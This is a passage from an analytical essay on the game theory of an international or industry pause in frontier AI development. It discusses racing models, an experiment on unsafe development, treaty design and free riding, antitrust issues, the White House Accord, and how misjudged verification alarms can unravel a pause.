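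Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), and the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone. The leader could raise its own chance only from 88% to 97%, which isn't worth a 15% risk of disaster. So the leader will pause if the laggard does, but the laggard will do the same only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good (C ≥ 3.6).

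Roussel and colleagues find four strategic "worlds". Both states pause in the first and race in the second. In the third, they have a trust problem, the stag hunt of earlier sections. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the laggard races. The next table lists the values of C that their formulas give for leads of different sizes, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Trust problem | Both pause |
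|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | Never | 2.8 to 4.3 | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |
| 95% | Never | Below 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |

A small lead is worse than no lead in one respect, because it widens the range of C in which mutual racing is the only equilibrium. The laggard already has a lot to gain by cutting corners, and the leader is not far enough ahead to ignore the laggard. With a large lead, the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, so whether both pause depends on the laggard.

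Sharing the prize makes a pause easier. In the 88% row, if W falls from 1 to 0.7 while the gap and uncertainty stay the same, the laggard joins once C reaches 2.2 instead of 3.6. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because a burst of speed then does less to decide the winner. Doubling σ with the same capability gap lowers the laggard's threshold for C to 1.6.

The model's most serious weakness is how it defines a pause. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the winner's prize. The choice is therefore between careful and hasty development, and a laggard that agrees to pause should still expect to lose, only more slowly. Under a true moratorium nobody would win while it lasted, which should suit the laggard better. But a state that broke the moratorium would be racing against a rival that had stopped, so the temptation to defect could also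 be greater.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as partly uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always succeeds. The 15% figure also sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing. They base the danger on expert surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as losing control permanently. The paper offers no comparable evidence for the speed. Each state also moves only once, so neither can detect a defection and respond to it.

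They also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would move the world towards a pause. Their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 to 2025, including an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. This is stronger evidence of growing concern among researchers and the public than of a change in how governments weigh the risk. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing benefits them. It says the model doesn't predict a pause but shows that one need not be against a state's interest.

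### An experiment on falling behind

The laggard in this model takes risks because they improve its odds. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people behave similarly. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in every round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, far more than anyone could expect to earn from the rounds.

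Only players who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from it. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants in the main analysis | Unsafe choices after the first round |
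|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. People did not choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how they raced. The researchers added the 10% treatment after the first results had failed to match their model.

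They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. The finding in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again, possibly because players who like taking risks get ahead by taking them. The title therefore overstates the result, although a more modest version of it may be true.

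We can learn little from the experiment about how a laggard state would treat a pause. The players started level, so nobody had to accept an initial handicap, and they had no agreement to keep or break. More importantly, a setback hurt only the winner, whereas an uncontrolled AI would hurt both sides. The imitation result is more useful because it fits the tit-for-tat play in older experiments and suggests that one side's haste can spread. Contrary to the prediction, raising the risk from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that states will hold back once the danger crosses a calculated threshold.

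### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

Earlier sections treated a long future as good for cooperation because each side then has more to lose by cheating. Fearon agrees, but points out that a long future also makes it more rewarding to hold out for better terms. If a treaty will fix the ranking for thirty years, a slightly higher rank is worth months or years of delay.

In his model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they chose. Each prefers a different deal, and both lose something every year until one gives in. Suppose the dispute is over who gets a benefit worth 1 a year, r is the annual discount rate, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal. Unless one side gives in at once, the average wait is

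1 / (r(c₁ + c₂)).

If each state loses 5 a year and discounts the future by 10% a year, the average wait is one year. If the states are more patient and discount the future by only 5%, the wait is two years, and it grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero. So the patience that would make a treaty stable can also prevent the parties from ever signing it.

The same reasoning favours short agreements. The terms of a six-month pause matter less than those of the decades-long halt that MIRI proposes, so negotiators have less reason to hold out for better ones. However, a short pause has a known last round, which weakens the incentive to comply. Governments would also still fight over its terms if they expected them to set a precedent for the next pause.

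The formula also implies that the two sides should settle sooner if each month of racing badly harms them both. But when each state is unsure how much delay hurts the other, the one that loses less by waiting holds out longer and tends to get its preferred deal. A government therefore has a reason to look unworried about AI even if it is worried. Guo's statement could be a real refusal to slow down or the opening position of a country that would slow down on better terms, and outsiders can't tell which from the statement alone.

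Fearon's result depends on limiting states to two possible deals. When states can propose any compromise and know each other's interests, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Long delays return only in some models where each side hides what it would accept. His historical evidence is suggestive. By the time of SALT I, the US–Soviet arms talks that ended in 1972, satellites had made it possible to count missiles, and the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. He warns against concluding from such cases that cheating rarely matters, because states seldom negotiate seriously when they think a deal would be unenforceable. Better inspections of AI might therefore start serious negotiations and also expose a dispute over ranking that states had previously been able to avoid.

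### What each set of terms would do

The terms of a freeze affect whether states cheat as well as whether they sign. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of being caught in time keeps each side honest. Suppose the terms favour the leader, so that the pause is worth 3.0 to it and 2.0 to the laggard, instead of 2.5 to each. A 9% chance is then enough to keep the leader honest, but the laggard needs 55%. Fearon also concludes from his model that, between two equally powerful states, lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. A state that would suffer badly without a deal will tolerate worse terms.

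**Equal ceilings** apply one limit to everyone, as MIRI's draft does for training compute. If the limit is on capability and only the leader has reached it, the laggard can legally catch up while the leader stands still, which gives the laggard a good reason to comply at first. The temptation to cheat grows once the two are level, and in Gan's model no monitoring can then deter cheating if even the smallest lead is decisive. An equal ceiling on compute, unlike one on capability, might leave the leader ahead for years because the leader has better algorithms.

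**Ratios** let the leader keep a fixed multiple of what the laggard has, as the Washington Naval Treaty did with battleships. The leader gains status and spare capacity to respond to a breakout. The laggard gets less from complying and is more tempted to cheat, unless the alternative is falling even further behind. Negotiators could set a ratio for chips fairly easily, although they would have to agree on how to compare different chips. They could not set one for research skill, so a fixed ratio of chips would not guarantee a fixed ratio of capability.

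**Catch-up allowances** let the laggard grow faster than the leader up to an agreed point. A laggard caught cheating would lose the rest of its allowance, so the allowance deters cheating most while much of it remains. The leader gives up its lead and may be tempted to break out of the agreement before the lead is gone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, shrinking the lead from the 88% row to the 73% row can help or hurt. If C is 3, the laggard would race at the larger gap even if the leader paused, and the smaller gap makes a mutual pause possible if the two sides trust each other. If C is 4, both would already pause at the larger gap, and shrinking it makes the pause depend on trust.

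**Shared benefits** reduce W by promising the loser part of what the winner gains, such as medicines, cheap access to models or a share of the revenue. Both sides then have less reason to cheat, and the laggard gains most because it is more likely to lose. The commitment problem remains, since the loser may be unable to hold the winner to its promise. Benefits that start during the pause are more credible than promises about what happens after superintelligence.

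Each side has an obvious reason to share **safety knowledge**, because it is safer if the other makes fewer mistakes. Sharing helps during a pause if existing models or continuing research are still dangerous, and matched safety research prolonged the agreement in Gan's model. But sharing also makes breaking the pause less frightening. If shared methods cut the risk of racing from 15% to 5% without slowing anyone down, the value of C at which the laggard will join a pause rises from 3.6 to 12.7 in the 88% row. So the safest knowledge to share is whatever helps a careful developer more than a hasty one, such as tests that take months to run.

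Stafford and Trager, in a preliminary draft, study a bolder exchange in which the leader shares knowledge about capabilities. The laggard gives up research towards transformative AI, and the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap stays constant. The leader keeps going, so this isn't a mutual pause, but it shows what might persuade a laggard to hold back. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused. The two sides race if either breaks the bargain.

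The exchange can fail if the gap is too small or too large. In one example, both sides keep the deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather try to win. If it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything. This result holds only when the stakes are high and ordinary advances are moderately valuable. When ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal.

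Stafford and Trager find that a deal giving a laggard technology in return for restraint can sometimes survive even if one side cannot see whether the other is cheating. The laggard may prefer a steady supply of free technology to an expensive and risky secret project. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Those states objected to the first American and Soviet drafts, and the final text of 1968 included a duty to share peaceful technology. However, some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, and knowledge about ordinary AI could help a secret project in the same way.

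**Payments** let the leader keep its position and compensate the laggard in money, so both can gain. But regular payments deter cheating less than an equal deal does, because a laggard that cheats in secret keeps collecting the money until it is caught. In the unequal pause worth 3.0 to the leader and 2.0 to the laggard, a payment of 0.5 a round lowers the chance of detection needed to keep the laggard honest from 55% to 44%, compared with 32% in an equal deal. A single payment in advance has no effect on cheating, because the laggard keeps it either way.

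In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader's payments to the laggard can also unravel. The leader continues its research and pulls further ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then it stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before it is too far behind, and a leader that foresees that may never start paying. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat. A mutual pause would also avoid it, since neither side pulls ahead. But if the laggard kept adding chips during the pause, its threat to race would grow, and it could ask for more money every year.

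## The number of actors and those who stay outside

Most of the models so far have two players, but a real slowdown would need several companies and governments to hold back at once. If each party independently complies with probability 0.9, the chance of full compliance is 59% with five parties and 35% with ten. For ten parties to have a 90% chance of full compliance, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

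These figures assume that the parties choose independently, but real parties watch each other and read the same news. If ten parties each have a 90% chance of complying and always act alike, the chance that all of them comply is still 90%. But a breach can also spread when parties react to each other, since under a grim trigger one defection ends everyone's restraint. In an early model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that additional teams can make the race more dangerous.

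### Why some countries do better outside a treaty

A larger group also makes free riding easier, because a country can gain safety from others' restraint without restraining itself. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied this problem in treaties that no third party can enforce. The following numbers illustrate a simplified version of his model.

Ten countries each decide whether to restrain their pollution. A country that does so loses 3.5 but adds 1 to every country's payoff, including its own. No country restrains its pollution alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten restrained their pollution, each would get 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

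If the countries that sign a treaty did whatever was best for the signatories as a group, four signatories would restrain themselves but three would not. With three, each act of restraint would sacrifice 3.5 and bring the signatories only 3 in total.

| Signatories | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none) |

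A coalition of four is stable. If one signatory leaves, the other three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. Each of the six outsiders gets eight times the payoff of a signatory, and the treaty achieves 40% of what full cooperation would. A coalition of all ten is not stable, because if one left, the other nine would still gain by continuing to restrain themselves, and the leaver would get 9 instead of 6.5.

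Lowering the cost of restraint doesn't solve the problem. If restraint costs 1.5, only two countries sign, achieving 20% of the possible gain. If it costs 9.5, all ten sign but gain 0.5 each. In this model, membership is widest when cooperation achieves least. Barrett likewise concludes that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

Real environmental treaties are much bigger than this, with 25 members on average, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. But a treaty can attract members by requiring little of them. In its first period, the Kyoto Protocol committed 35 countries to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds trade to a version of the model that otherwise allows at most three signatories. With trade, stable coalitions can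 be much larger, but they don't bring correspondingly deeper cuts.

### When one holdout is enough

In Barrett's model, each country's restraint helps regardless of what the others do. AI restraint may not work this way. If a single actor can cause a catastrophe, safety depends on the least restrained actor able to build a dangerous system.

In a version of the example where every country gets 10 if all ten restrain themselves and 0 otherwise, a country whose nine partners hold back gets 6.5 by joining them and 0 by defecting, so it can't free ride. But it loses 3.5 if it holds back and anyone else races. It should hold back only if the chance that all nine others comply is at least 35%, which requires each of them to be about 89% likely to comply. With a single partner, 35% would be enough, so this is a stag hunt in which each country needs more trust in every other as the number of countries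 grows.

The temptation to free ride returns if racing can bring a reward. A developer confident that it can control its own AI may see everyone else's restraint as a chance to win, and doesn't believe that racing would destroy the safety their restraint was meant to secure. A country with no frontier lab can also free ride, for instance by renting data centres to foreign developers and keeping inspectors out.

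How much a partial coalition achieves depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that each of ten racing projects has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 40% if all ten race, 26% if four hold back and 5% if only one races. The four then reduce the risk by holding back, and the other six have the same reason to stay out as in Barrett's model. But if the danger lies in a level of capability that is unsafe for whoever reaches it first, the four only postpone it until the best outsider gets there. That delay can still reduce the risk substantially. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause by the leader alone cuts it by nearly two-thirds if safety research continues.

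### Who would have to join

At least four groups matter, and they control different things.

| Party | What it controls | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the leading Chinese labs | Training of the most capable models | An immediate breakout |
| The governments that host them, above all the United States and China | Domestic law and state-run projects | Companies defect legally, or a state continues in secret |
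| Chip suppliers such as Nvidia, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, with their governments | Who can get new chips | Outsiders buy enough chips to race |
| Fast followers that release open-weight models | Whether anyone can download a capable model | Actors outside the agreement build on the released model |

A host government may hesitate for economic reasons as well as strategic ones. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth is in those shares.

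Because few companies can make advanced chips, fewer countries need to join an agreement. ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most leading AI chips. If a few suppliers and their governments refuse to equip outsiders, most countries can't race and don't need to sign. Refusing would do less to stop a country that already has a large stock of chips or can make its own.

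Falling costs increase the number of actors an agreement must cover. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the rate Barnett reports, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $111 million in two years and $12 million in four. Many more companies, and eventually universities and criminal groups, could then afford it. Fifty actors that are each 99% likely to comply have a 61% chance of all complying, about the same as five actors that are each 90% likely to comply. An agreement could therefore become more fragile as the number of actors grows, even if none of them becomes less likely to comply.

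Because nobody can recall a released model, open-weight developers would have to join before any of them reached the danger level.

### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, escaped the small coalitions of Barrett's model. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. Three of its provisions dealt with countries that might have preferred to stay out:

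- Members banned trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members.
- The treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.
- A fund, agreed in 1990, paid developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. China and India joined after members had agreed to create it.

The ten-country example shows how these provisions support each other. Suppose an outsider loses 0.6 for each member that refuses to trade with it, and ignore what members lose. With four members, an outsider gets 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With five members, it gets 2 by staying out and 2.5 by joining, so it joins, and so do the remaining countries. A rule that the treaty takes effect only with five members brings membership to five, and a small payment to the fifth country could do the same.

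Kyoto also had a participation threshold, but it had no trade penalty for outsiders and set no emissions targets for developing countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The comparison doesn't prove that trade restrictions made the difference, because replacing fossil fuels was a much bigger job. Relatively few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead, but there is no substitute for being ahead in AI.

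An AI treaty could borrow each provision. Members could refuse to supply outsiders with advanced chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing and their best models. This would put more pressure on a country that depends on imports than on one that makes its own chips. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten, but it could offer to relax the restrictions if China joined.

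The participation threshold would need a different formula from Montreal's. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, the United States has 72% of AI compute, which would satisfy Montreal's two-thirds rule on its own. China has about 10%, so a threshold would have to be above 90% to make its membership necessary. Naming the countries that must ratify would be simpler. The equivalent of Montreal's fund might be cheap access to approved models, plus help with the cost of inspections.

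An AI slowdown agreement that worked as well as the Montreal Protocol might still not be enough. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical the protocol bans, had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years, and the ozone layer could tolerate the lapse. But if one secret AI project can cause a catastrophe, an agreement has to prevent anyone from cheating undetected for several years.

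### Companies in one country

In the United States, the law currently makes a private pact harder to keep. On 18 September, six days after the labs' leaders endorsed a slower pace, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege an unlawful agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Similar posts on the same day are much weaker evidence of an agreement than the formal pact that Felstead considers.

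Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Most of the specialists on a panel questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption, but many thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is plausible for sharing test methods but less so for a joint limit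 on development. Agency guidance also wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

A statute would avoid the problem and make the number of companies matter less. In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes pausing the best choice whatever the others do, so a company no longer has to trust each of its nine rivals. If regulators catch only half the violators, the penalty must exceed 2. If a company expects to win a trillion-dollar market, regulators' power to shut down its data centres may therefore deter it more than any realistic fine.

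### When rewards and penalties help

Penalties can also be unnecessary or harmful, according to *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Its model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whatever strategy earns others the most rather than calculate an equilibrium. Pairs of developers race for a large prize under rules much like those of Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their earnings. Some developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

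When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the results fall into three zones.

| Risk of a setback | Better for the developers as a group | What developers end up doing | Effect of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cutting corners | Cutting corners | Potentially harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Cutting corners | Helpful |
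| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | None |

The middle zone contains both games from earlier sections. Suppose the prize is spread over the steps of the race and each step's share counts as 1. Two safe developers split that share and get 0.5 each (R), while a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing (S). If the risk is 60%, an unsafe developer gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 against a safe rival (T) and half that, 0.3, against another unsafe one (P). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Above a 67% risk, R exceeds T and the game is a stag hunt, but developers still choose to be unsafe until the risk reaches 78%, because a developer that is safe alone gets nothing.

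At a 60% risk, either a penalty of 0.2 for unsafe development or a reward of 0.2 for safe development is enough to shift developers towards safety. A successful penalty costs little because few developers incur it, while a reward must be paid to every developer that behaves well. But a regulator that struggles to find violators may do better with rewards, which give companies a reason to volunteer evidence of their safety.

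Adding competitors widens the middle zone, the range of risks over which regulation is useful. The zone's upper edge rises from 78% to about 94% with five developers and about 98% with ten. This happens because a safe developer wins a share only if no other developer cuts corners, which becomes less likely as the field grows.

The lower edge is more doubtful because Han and colleagues judge outcomes by the developers' average payoff. In the main version, a setback hurts only the developer that caused it. They find that sharing the harm among the developers doesn't change the results, but they leave out harm to people outside the race. A 30% chance of human extinction would not justify leaving developers alone. The model fits setbacks such as product failures and lawsuits much better than an irreversible catastrophe.

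### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

So far, the US government has relied mostly on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

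The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the six companies accepted some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee's first compliance review |

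The accord sets no deadline for the auditors, and its commitments remain voluntary. More importantly, none of them limits how fast a company develops AI, so the accord is not a slowdown agreement and its signatories give up little by keeping it. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. The auditors could later help verify a slowdown agreement if they gain enough access and independence.

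The week before the signing, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump, citing the US lead, said of further cooperation, "Why would I want to do anything?"

Congress could go further, though none of the three major proposals Transformer described in early December had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Limits on capability growth are closer to an enforceable speed limit, since a company waiting for release approval can keep improving its model internally.

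### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want barriers to entry to protect their position (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

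The charge is hard to dismiss because barriers to entry would make a slowdown easier to maintain. With fewer capable developers, regulators have fewer companies to watch, and each company has fewer rivals to fear. A rule that raises those barriers could therefore both improve public safety and increase the leading companies' profits, whatever its supporters intend.

The design of a slowdown agreement determines which developers it burdens most. A limit that applies only above the capability of today's best models restrains the leaders first and lets newcomers catch up. An expensive licence for every developer, even those far behind the frontier, burdens newcomers most and slows the leaders much less. Private talks between the leaders could also spread from safety to prices or release dates, which is a good reason to have a regulator set the limit in public.

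## Misjudging a rival's progress

An agreement can collapse even if nobody breaks it. Suppose the United States and China have each declared all their chips, but inspectors can't rule out another 5,000 hidden in either country. The United States plans for the worst case and moves 5,000 of its permitted chips into a hardened reserve, so that it could restart quickly if China cheated. China can't tell whether this is a reserve or the start of a breakout, so its worst case rises from 5,000 chips to 10,000, and it builds a reserve of that size. The United States now has to allow for 15,000. Each country now has evidence that the other is preparing to cheat.

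Misjudging a rival's progress can create a security dilemma even within a slowdown agreement. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that hedging that seems reasonable to one side looks like aggression to another. It is sensible for a government to plan for the worst if a surprise could ruin it, but both sides may then plan as if they were behind, even though at most one of them can be.

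### Gaps that turned out not to exist

| Fear | What Americans expected or feared | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Germany might build one first | The German army gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942 |
| Bomber gap | Several hundred Soviet long-range bombers by about 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| Missile gap | Hundreds of Soviet intercontinental missiles as early as 1959 | 4 in 1961, against 40 American ones |

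The missile figures come from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to make the Americans give way, but they built more missiles. They kept building after learning the truth in 1961, and by 1965 they had over 1,000.

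Fear of Germany also affected how much risk the Manhattan Project accepted. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu et al. report that some worry persisted until after the first test. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail.

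Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Western governments also badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. History therefore gives more reason to consider who made an estimate than to discount every alarming one. The US Air Force, for example, wanted more bombers and missiles, and it produced some of the highest figures for Soviet forces.

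Rendall and colleagues see a similar problem in AI. They doubt the claim that China is racing to superintelligence, and note that much of the lobbying that promotes it comes from American technology companies, which benefit from policies meant to win a race. If Washington acts on the claim, Beijing may feel compelled to start racing.

### When most alarms are false

Inspectors can rule out some of a government's fears about a rival, but their evidence will often be ambiguous. Suppose that 5% of rivals cheat, and that inspectors catch 80% of those that cheat and wrongly flag 10% of those that comply. Out of 1,000 rivals, they would flag 40 of the 50 that cheat and 95 of the 950 that comply. Only 40 of the 135 flagged rivals, or about 30%, would actually be cheating.

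How much a government should infer from an alarm therefore depends on what it believed beforehand. An official who already thought the rival was as likely to be cheating as complying should be 89% sure it is cheating after the same alarm. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, made this point about American disputes over Soviet compliance, in which two groups could look at the same evidence and rationally reach opposite conclusions. In a later dispute, over a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American officials worried that the Soviets' declared inventory didn't match CIA records of production. A mismatch in a count of AI chips would be similar evidence.

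Whether to respond also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If there is a 30% chance that the alarm is real, treating it as real makes sense only if leaving a cheat unanswered is at least 2.4 times as bad as punishing a rival that complied. A government that fears a decisive breakout will easily conclude that leaving a cheat unanswered is that much worse.

Better inspections may not make alarms more believable, because they can deter so much cheating that most of the remaining alarms are false. Suppose a new system catches 90% of cheats, wrongly flags only 5% of compliers, and deters all but 1% of rivals from cheating. Only about 15% of its alarms would then be real. O'Neill uses this kind of reasoning against the Reagan administration officials who judged a verification system by how unambiguous its evidence was.

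A government also should not wait for near certainty before it responds. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) models a defender unsure who attacked it. The paper finds that reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but pursuing too much certainty can weaken it.

### How hard to punish an uncertain violation

Under a grim trigger, one false alarm ends the pause for good. If each round has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the pause will last about ten rounds on average even if nobody cheats.

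*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes a more forgiving rule for cartels. In its model, firms agree to limit output but can't see what the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all compete freely for a fixed time and then go back to limiting output. In one example, similar to estimates for American railways in the 1880s, a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year.

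Firms fight these price wars even though they all know that nobody has cheated, because cheating would be profitable if low prices drew no response.

The table below applies the same rule to a pause and shows how much each response lowers the payoffs. An alarm sounds 80% of the time when a side cheats and 10% of the time when neither does. After an alarm, both sides race for a set number of rounds and then resume the pause. The payoffs are Gan's (R = 2.5, P = 1.0), and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before.

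| Response to every alarm | Average payoff per round if nobody cheats | Largest temptation (T) it deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| Race for one round | 2.38 | 3.4 |
| Race for eight rounds | 1.99 | 6.1 |
| Race forever | 1.79 | 7.5 |

With Gan's value of 3.2 for T, one round of racing is enough, and more rounds would only increase the harm from false alarms. If a breakout is worth 6 instead, the parties need to race for eight rounds after every alarm, and most of those rounds will follow false alarms.

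Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, found the same relationship in a model of tariffs without false alarms. Two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Other scholars think governments should treat most apparent violations as problems to solve together, because violations are rarely deliberate and retaliation can set off a long chain of reprisals. Downs and colleagues reply that this approach has worked mainly because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. An AI pause would require much more, so consultation is a reasonable response to a clerical discrepancy but would not be enough if a state had an undeclared data centre.

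The economist David Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that responding mildly to weak evidence generally works worse than responding more harshly but only to stronger evidence, because weak evidence is poorer at telling good behaviour from bad. But with AI, stronger evidence takes time to gather, and the harsher punishment may be a race that kills everyone.

Unlike Green and Porter's firms, states also don't know that nobody cheated. A government that has complied and then faces retaliation will see the retaliation as the first breach. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes how, when each side believes itself innocent and the other guilty, compromise looks like backing down to a bully and each side waits for an apology. For a pause to resume after a punishment, both governments need to accept that the alarm may have been nobody's fault.

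Misperception can also wear down restraint without alarming either side. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, written during the Cold War, George Downs and David Rocke simulate rivals with biased perceptions of each other, including cautious ones who answer a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. If each side notices only 80% of the other's restraint and returns 80% of what it notices, the fifth reply is about 11% the size of the original gesture.

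### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

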